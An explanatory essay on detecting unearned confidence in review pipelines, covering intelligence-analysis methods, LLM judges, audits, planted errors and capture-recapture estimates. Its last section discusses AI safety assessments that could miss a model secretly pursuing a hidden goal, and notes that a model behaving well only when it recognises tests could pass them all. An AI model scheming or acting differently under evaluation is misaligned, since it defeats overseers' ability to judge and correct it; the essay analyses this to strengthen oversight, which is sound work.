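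The distinction matters because two 70% judgments can differ in how easily they would change. A judgment based on a single source could collapse if that source proved false, while one based on several independent sources would change much less. But a confidence label helps only if the person who assigns it recognizes when the evidence is weak. The 2002 estimate already included confidence levels and listed Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons under "high", but readers would have learned more from a count of the independent sources.

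Readers also need to see the scale where the terms appear. Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the directive's terms on 924 people. Without a guide, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after each term raised this to 66%, while a table that people had to click to open made little difference.

Schwenk (1990) reviewed laboratory experiments and found that assigning a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view led to better decisions than expert advice alone. But Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a person who really disagreed prompted more and better solutions than someone assigned to disagree. An assigned critic may be easier to dismiss because everyone knows that the objections are part of the job.

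The WMD Commission recommended official contrarian groups but called them an incomplete solution, since analysts also need to test alternatives as they weigh each piece of evidence. It warned that contrarians shouldn't only argue that a threat is worse than everyone thinks. For Iraq, they could usefully have made the best case that the weapons no longer existed, or rewritten the biological section without Curveball's reporting.

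Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method developed at the CIA by Richards Heuer, builds such alternatives into the work. Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence, mark how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favor the explanation with the least evidence against it. Part of the table for Iraq might have looked like this:

| Evidence | If Iraq had active programs | If Iraq had ended them |
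|---|---|---|
| It bought equipment through front companies | Expected | Also expected, since it bought ordinary goods this way |
| It couldn't account for old weapons | Expected | Possible, if it had destroyed them secretly |
| Inspectors found no active programs in late 2002 | Possible, if Iraq hid them well | Expected |

The table shows that the front companies, which analysts had treated as a sign of weapons work, hardly favored either explanation. However, the method doesn't check whether a source is lying. If analysts entered Curveball's reports as separate pieces of evidence, the method could make the overcounting worse.

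Tests with analysts have been disappointing. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with a known statistical answer. Those who used it didn't follow all its steps. There was mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports an existing belief, and the method may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. One short exercise can't show what years of practice would do, but it doesn't support raising confidence just because analysts used the method.

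Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. But the researchers cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that those for competing explanations added up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts. Averaging helped because the analysts made different mistakes with the same information. It would have done much less for the Iraq estimate, where the information was false and most of the analysts believed it.

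## How a pipeline can detect confidence it has not earned

Agreement looks the same whether the reviewers are all right or all wrong. If three verifiers approve each of 1,000 drafts from the policy assistant, the company has 3,000 approvals, even if every draft contains a flaw that all three miss. To find out how often a unanimous verdict is right, a pipeline needs evidence from outside the reviewers, such as a careful human check, a planted flaw or the result of running the code.

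### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement is more informative. When two reviewers give different verdicts on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be their error rates, *d* the share of items on which they disagree, and *b* the share on which both are wrong. Then

*e*₁ + *e*₂ = *d* + 2*b*.

Anyone can measure *d*, the rate at which two reviewers disagree, without an answer key. If *d* is 30%, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them has an error rate of 15% or more. But you can't work out *b*, the share of items both get wrong, from *d* alone. In the pooled results of Berger and colleagues, people and AI systems disagreed on 34% of cases, yet their error rates added up to 54%, because both were wrong on another 10%, which counts toward each error rate.

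*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds an alarm on this logic. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks whether any possible mix of right answers would let both judges meet it. If none would, at least one judge is below the minimum. The alarm is never false as long as the questions have right answers, but it can't identify the faulty judge. Two judges who agree on everything never set it off, since both could be perfect.

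The paper's example doesn't work, however. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the first, the second or a tie. One called ten pairs ties and the other only three. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they can't both have been right more than half the time on every type of case. But suppose the first answer was better in 5 pairs, the second in 15, and the other 5 were ties. Both graders could then have cast the published votes and been right on at least 60% of each type. The logic is sound, but proving that a grader is bad takes more disagreement than this.

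### Auditing the cases on which everyone agrees

The most direct test is to draw a random sample of the cases that every reviewer approved and have someone check them thoroughly, without seeing the verdicts. If a share *p* of all such approved cases is flawed, the chance of finding no flaws in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so an audit that finds no flaws in *n* cases gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate.

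| Cases audited, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error in 100 cases raises the limit to 4.7%, and two raise it to 6.2%.

A small audit can expose serious overconfidence, but audits can rarely prove that near certainty is justified. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous labels. An audit of 30 such labels would find no errors about 6% of the time, while an audit of 100 would almost certainly find at least one. But to justify the 99.98% confidence implied by assuming that the judges erred independently, an auditor would have to check about 15,000 labels without finding an error.

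The limit also assumes that the auditor catches every flaw. If the auditor catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. An auditor who relies on the same model as the reviewers may catch almost none of the errors that the reviewers share.

Many pipelines instead send people only the cases on which reviewers disagree, as the hybrid confirmation tree does. This is an efficient way to correct errors, but it never tests the cases where everyone has made the same mistake. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate that remains among cases nobody checks:

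*r* = *e*(1 − *R*) / (1 − *s*),

where *e* is the error rate before the check, *R* is the share of errors that the check covers, and *s* is the share of all cases that it covers. For the pooled results, with *e* = 23%, *R* = 57% and *s* = 34%, it gives about 15%, in line with the 85% accuracy of agreed verdicts calculated earlier.

This calculation isn't possible if a pipeline checks only disputes, because *R* depends on the number of errors left behind, which those checks don't measure. Also checking a few agreed cases would fix that. With 1,000 cases, checking 5% of the agreed ones adds 33 checks to the 340 for disputes. If 15% of agreed verdicts were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in those 33 would be about 0.5%.

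### How much of the audit a model can do

Human checks are expensive, so a pipeline can have a model judge do most of the audit and correct its results with a small number of human labels. The judge scores a large set of items, and people supply the true labels for a small random subset. The judge's average score on that subset minus the average human label estimates the judge's average error. Subtracting this error from the judge's average score on the full set gives an unbiased estimate of the average true label.

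Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human labels this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, however many items the judge scores. They proved that no unbiased method can do better with labels drawn at random. They also proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels. An audit that needed 600 would still need 300.

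The actual saving is often smaller. The reviewer in the earlier examples, who approves 90% of sound items and 30% of flawed ones, agrees with the truth on 86% of items when 80% are sound. But ρ² is only about 0.34, so 300 human labels plus unlimited verdicts from this reviewer would be worth about 450 human labels. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on academic questions and chatbot comparisons, almost all gains above a factor of two came when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models they tested are now old, but the theorem applies to any judge.

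A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a small bias either. A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can still score a model 15 points too high or too low. It can also rank models in reverse order of quality if it marks them against its own answers and each model gets right everything the judge does and more. This is the extreme case of a distortion that Kim and colleagues found when a judge marked other models this way.

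The largest possible gain doubles to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialized judge.

### Planting errors

An audit shows how many flaws got through, but finding even a few may take hundreds of checks. Seeded errors measure the false approval rate directly. If reviewers pass 6 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated rate is 12%. If they pass none, the true rate could still be about 6%, by the same 3/*n* rule.

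*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) recounts Mills's 1972 proposal to plant errors in software. If testers find 16 of 20 planted errors and 40 real ones, they have presumably found 80% of the real errors too, so the program had about 50 real errors. This works only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Musa and colleagues objected that planted errors are much easier to find.

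A recent experiment with AI reviewers supports that objection. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models a specification and a module of code for a computer chip, and asked whether the module was correct. For 42 designs, the test included both a real bug, usually made by a code-writing model, and an artificial one, made by changing a single operation. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). A company that tested its reviewers with the artificial bugs would have underestimated their false approval rate about threefold. Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug changes one visible detail, while a model's own bug is in code that the model generated to look right.

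Clanuwat found the same pattern in other reviewers. Every review system tested did worse on real mistakes in papers than on planted contradictions. The best mistakes to plant may be ones the pipeline's own models once made and someone later caught, although even these exclude mistakes nobody has caught.

Planted errors also need to include deletions as well as inserted mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models quickly found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice. The best of 11 systems found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no system found were all deletions. One removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. A test with only inserted mistakes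 would have suggested that the combined systems miss almost nothing.

One could try to correct for this by estimating how common each type of error is in real papers. If reviewers catch 10% of errors of some type, the true number is about ten times what they find. But as Litvak points out, this correction fails for types that no system can catch, because reviewers report none and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

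Planting errors of varying severity also helps. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* describes 357 planted errors at three levels of severity, from a slightly misquoted value to a reversed conclusion. Most systems found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, so a single detection rate depends heavily on the mix of severities.

The test also has to include correct items, because a reviewer that rejects everything will catch every planted flaw. In Mahmud's main test, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of bugs but rejected 58.8% of correct modules. The test should also require reviewers to name the flaw. Llama 3.3 70B labeled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy, but identified the defect in only 41%.

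### Hiding earlier verdicts from some reviewers

To find out how much reviewers copy each other, a pipeline can hide the earlier verdicts from a random share of them and compare the two groups. Let *B* be the share of drafts that reviewers approve when they can't see the verifier's approval, and *S* the share when they can. If the difference comes entirely from copying, and reviewers copy with probability *c*, then *S* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*B*, so

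*c* = (*S* − *B*) / (1 − *B*).

The earlier example of a person who reads drafts that a verifier has approved gives some idea of the numbers.

| How the person responds to the verifier's approval | Approves, all drafts | Approves, flawed drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 85% | 30% |
| Copies it half the time | 93% | 65% |
| Reads less carefully | 88% | 60% |

With *B* at 85.4% and *S* at 92.7%, the formula correctly gives *c* = 0.5. The pipeline would need about 280 drafts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Less careful reading is much harder to detect from approval rates because the gap is only about 2 points, so the pipeline would need around 3,400 drafts per group. But less careful reading doubles the share of flawed drafts that get through, so the pipeline could detect it with only about 40 planted flaws in each group.

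The pipeline has to send people some drafts that the verifier rejected along with those it approved. Otherwise, hiding the verdict has no effect, because everyone knows that the verifier approved every draft they see. A higher approval rate among people who see the verdict is not necessarily bad, since a good verifier can make them more accurate. But it means that their approval depends partly on the verifier's verdict, so the pipeline shouldn't count it as a separate approval.

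Models respond to such hints as well. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), some models were told in advance how many errors a text contained. GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for matching the actual errors stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for matching errors rose from 0.28 to 0.51, so a hint can also improve the search. In either case, a pipeline that tells its reviewers how many flaws it planted no longer measures how they normally work.

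### Counting the flaws that reviewers miss together

Once a pipeline has a set of items with known answers, it can measure error correlation instead of assuming it. In the first worked example, the dependent reviewers both approved 48 of 200 flawed items, compared with 18 for independent reviewers. The correlation between the dependent reviewers' errors is therefore about 0.71. The pipeline should use the observed 24% as the panel's false approval rate.

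For a larger panel, it is better to count joint misses directly than to infer them from pairs. If Litvak's 11 systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. In fact, all 11 missed the same 7 of 100 errors. An estimate based on independence would have been far too optimistic, even though Litvak describes the models as surprisingly uncorrelated and combining them helped a great deal.

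The better the reviewers are, the more known flaws the pipeline needs to measure how often they miss the same ones. If two independent reviewers each approve 5% of flawed items, both should approve only one in 400, or two or three in 1,000. The measurements also need repeating when a model is updated, because the new version may share different mistakes with the rest of the panel.

Running the same reviewer again is a poor way to detect unearned confidence. When Mahmud ran each of three models five times per module, 93% to 94% of the modules got five identical verdicts, and a majority vote never improved accuracy.

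### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

When reviewers list specific flaws, their overlap seems to offer a way to estimate how many remain. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If two reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

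The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the reviewers find them independently. Suppose a report has 40 flaws, 20 easy and 20 hard, and each of two reviewers finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 16 easy flaws and 2 hard ones, 18 in all. On average, 13 of these are found by both reviewers (12.8 easy and 0.2 hard). The estimated total is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25 flaws, compared with the actual 40.

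| | Actual | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the report | 40 | 25 |
| Found by at least one reviewer | 23 | 23 |
| Still hidden | 17 | 2 |

The reviewers overlap so much because they both found the easy flaws, but a large overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many flaws are left. If every flaw were equally easy to find and each reviewer still found 18, they would have only about 8 in common, and the estimate would be right. The worst result would come from two copies of one model that list exactly the same flaws, because the formula would then estimate that no flaws are left.

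Statisticians have developed versions that allow some flaws to be harder to find. A simple one, the first-order jackknife, gives extra weight to flaws that only one of the *k* reviewers found:

*N* = flaws found + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × flaws found by exactly one reviewer.

In the example, this gives 23 + ½ × 10 = 28. With four such reviewers, the estimate rises to about 32, which is better but still implies 5 hidden flaws when there are 13. If these reviewers could not find the hard flaws at all, no formula based on their lists could detect them.

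Briand and colleagues tested several versions of capture-recapture on documents with known flaws, which software professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates were usually too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the best method's typical error was more than 27%. With four or five, methods that allow for some flaws being harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), a review of the field, found that most evaluations recommend the jackknife method. The estimates may be less accurate for model reviewers, which are probably more likely than the NASA inspectors to miss the same flaws.

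False alarms raise the estimate instead. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in ecology, where errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. If each reviewer in the example also reported six imaginary flaws, the estimate would be 24 × 24 / 13, or about 44. That is close to the true 40, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning. If it is still high after someone has removed the false alarms, there is reason to keep looking, but a low estimate doesn't justify ending the search.

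### Escalation with a guarantee

If a pipeline has some human labels, it can also use them to decide which verdicts to accept without a human check. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method for judges that choose the better of two texts:

1. People label a few hundred random cases, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each.
2. Starting with the highest confidence threshold, the method counts how often people disagree with the verdicts above it and calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement.
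3. It lowers the threshold step by step until that limit exceeds the rate the user will tolerate.
4. For new cases, the pipeline accepts verdicts above the chosen threshold and sends the rest to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If no judge is confident enough, the system abstains.

The guarantee depends on the upper limit. To guarantee at most 10% disagreement with 90% certainty, the method needs at least 22 accepted cases with no disagreements, because the absence of disagreement in a smaller sample could easily be luck.

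Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries with a target of 90% agreement with the human majority. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, it reached the target 90.8% of the time, as intended, and accepted verdicts on 55.7% of cases. Using GPT-4 alone, with a threshold that merely met the target on the labeled cases, succeeded only 47.5% of the time.

Because the labeled cases are a random sample, they include ones on which the judge is very confident. Pipelines that check only disputes never test those cases. But the guarantee holds only on average across accepted verdicts, so verdicts on one topic could be much worse. It also assumes that new cases resemble the labeled ones, although the method still met its targets when the new texts came from different models. And it covers only agreement with people, so if the judge and most people make the same mistake, the method counts it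 as a success.

### Checks that fail for different reasons

A check adds the most when it doesn't depend on the knowledge and habits that the reviewers share. Such checks include running code, opening a source document, and using a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof. Each works best at the handoff where it is easiest to apply, but each has its own gaps.

| Check | What it can expose | What it leaves unchecked |
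|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the tests match what users need |
| Opening the source | Claims that differ from the source | Whether the source is right and up to date |
| Proof checker | Steps that don't follow | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* compares reviewing with and without tools fairly directly. Given the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of planted numerical errors in astrophysics papers in a single response and 91% when it could run code and work in several steps. For mathematical errors, the figures were 55% and 71%. The tools didn't help with general problems, such as contradictions between methods and results.

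Source checks helped only where the models lacked knowledge. A system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers found 47% of planted citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning papers, it found 53%, while the best systems that weren't required to read the sources found 58% to 60%. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* attributes this to the models' better knowledge of the machine learning literature.

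Combining different kinds of check can also make a larger share of warnings false. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes tests on an artificial database of measurements from scientific papers, in which 15% of the records were wrong. Comparing each value with other papers' values for the same material caught 58% of the errors, and 98% of the warnings were right. Adding other kinds of check raised the share of errors caught to 81% but lowered the share of warnings that were right to 85%. Comparison with other papers couldn't help with materials that only one or two papers had measured. Most of the remaining errors were plausible values, which a human or model reader would also be most likely to accept.

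External checks can be wrong. Mahmud found that six of the 120 supposedly buggy modules worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed. Only one of the remaining modules had a bug that all 12 reviewers missed, and its specification contradicted the reference design.

### A safety assessment built from many findings

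These methods are hardest to apply when AI models help decide whether another AI model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which models do more and more of the research on keeping their successors under control. People or models then combine the findings into an overall estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. The paper warns that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the models doing the research are honest and every finding is correct.

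They give the example of ten papers that each present evidence that a model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before any tests, and a safe model passes every test. Each test relies on an assumption that has an 80% chance of being right. If the assumption is right, an unsafe model passes one time in three. If it is wrong, an unsafe model always passes.

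| Tests passed | Probability safe, separate assumptions | Probability safe, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 91% | 81% |
| 10 | 99.95% | 83% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 83% |

When a model passes ten checks that share an assumption, the results almost rule out that the model is unsafe, but only if the assumption is right. They provide no evidence against the possibility that the assumption is wrong and the model is unsafe, and ninety more passes wouldn't either.

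The team needs to record what each finding depends on, including its assumptions, its data and the models that produced and reviewed it. It can then recalculate the conclusion without each assumption in turn. In the example, dropping the shared assumption would return the estimate to 50%. Checking the findings one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each paper may report its own test accurately. Bowkis and colleagues suggest organizing the dependencies with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each claim depends on others. But people can map only the dependencies they know about. Models may share flaws from common training, human reviewers may share biases, and a group of findings can fail together even if no two of them appear correlated.

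Audits still help with the individual findings. If people redo 300 randomly chosen studies from the raw data and find no errors, probably at most 1% of the collection is flawed. But that 1% could include the study the conclusion depends on, so the team should also check the most important studies. The team can also hide earlier reviews from some reviewers, as in any other pipeline.

Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring detection rates by having one team prompt a model to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. This test would be useful, but it would probably overestimate detection rates. Training models on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice, so natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. A team could also run the entire process on a model trained to scheme and see whether the model passes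 as safe, which would test how the findings are combined as well as the findings themselves.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same question about safety techniques, since several layers of protection add little if they all fail under the same conditions. It recommends favoring research on techniques whose failures are likely to be unrelated to those of the leading ones. Its analysis is theoretical and covers only a sample of techniques, so how much their failures overlap in practice remains unknown.

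In most fields, later results expose mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because the first clear sign of an overconfident assessment could be a dangerous model already in use. Their argument applies less to problems that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had automated researchers develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the automated researchers hadn't optimized for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the methods did more than exploit the original benchmarks. But a model that recognized these tests and behaved well only during them could still pass every one.
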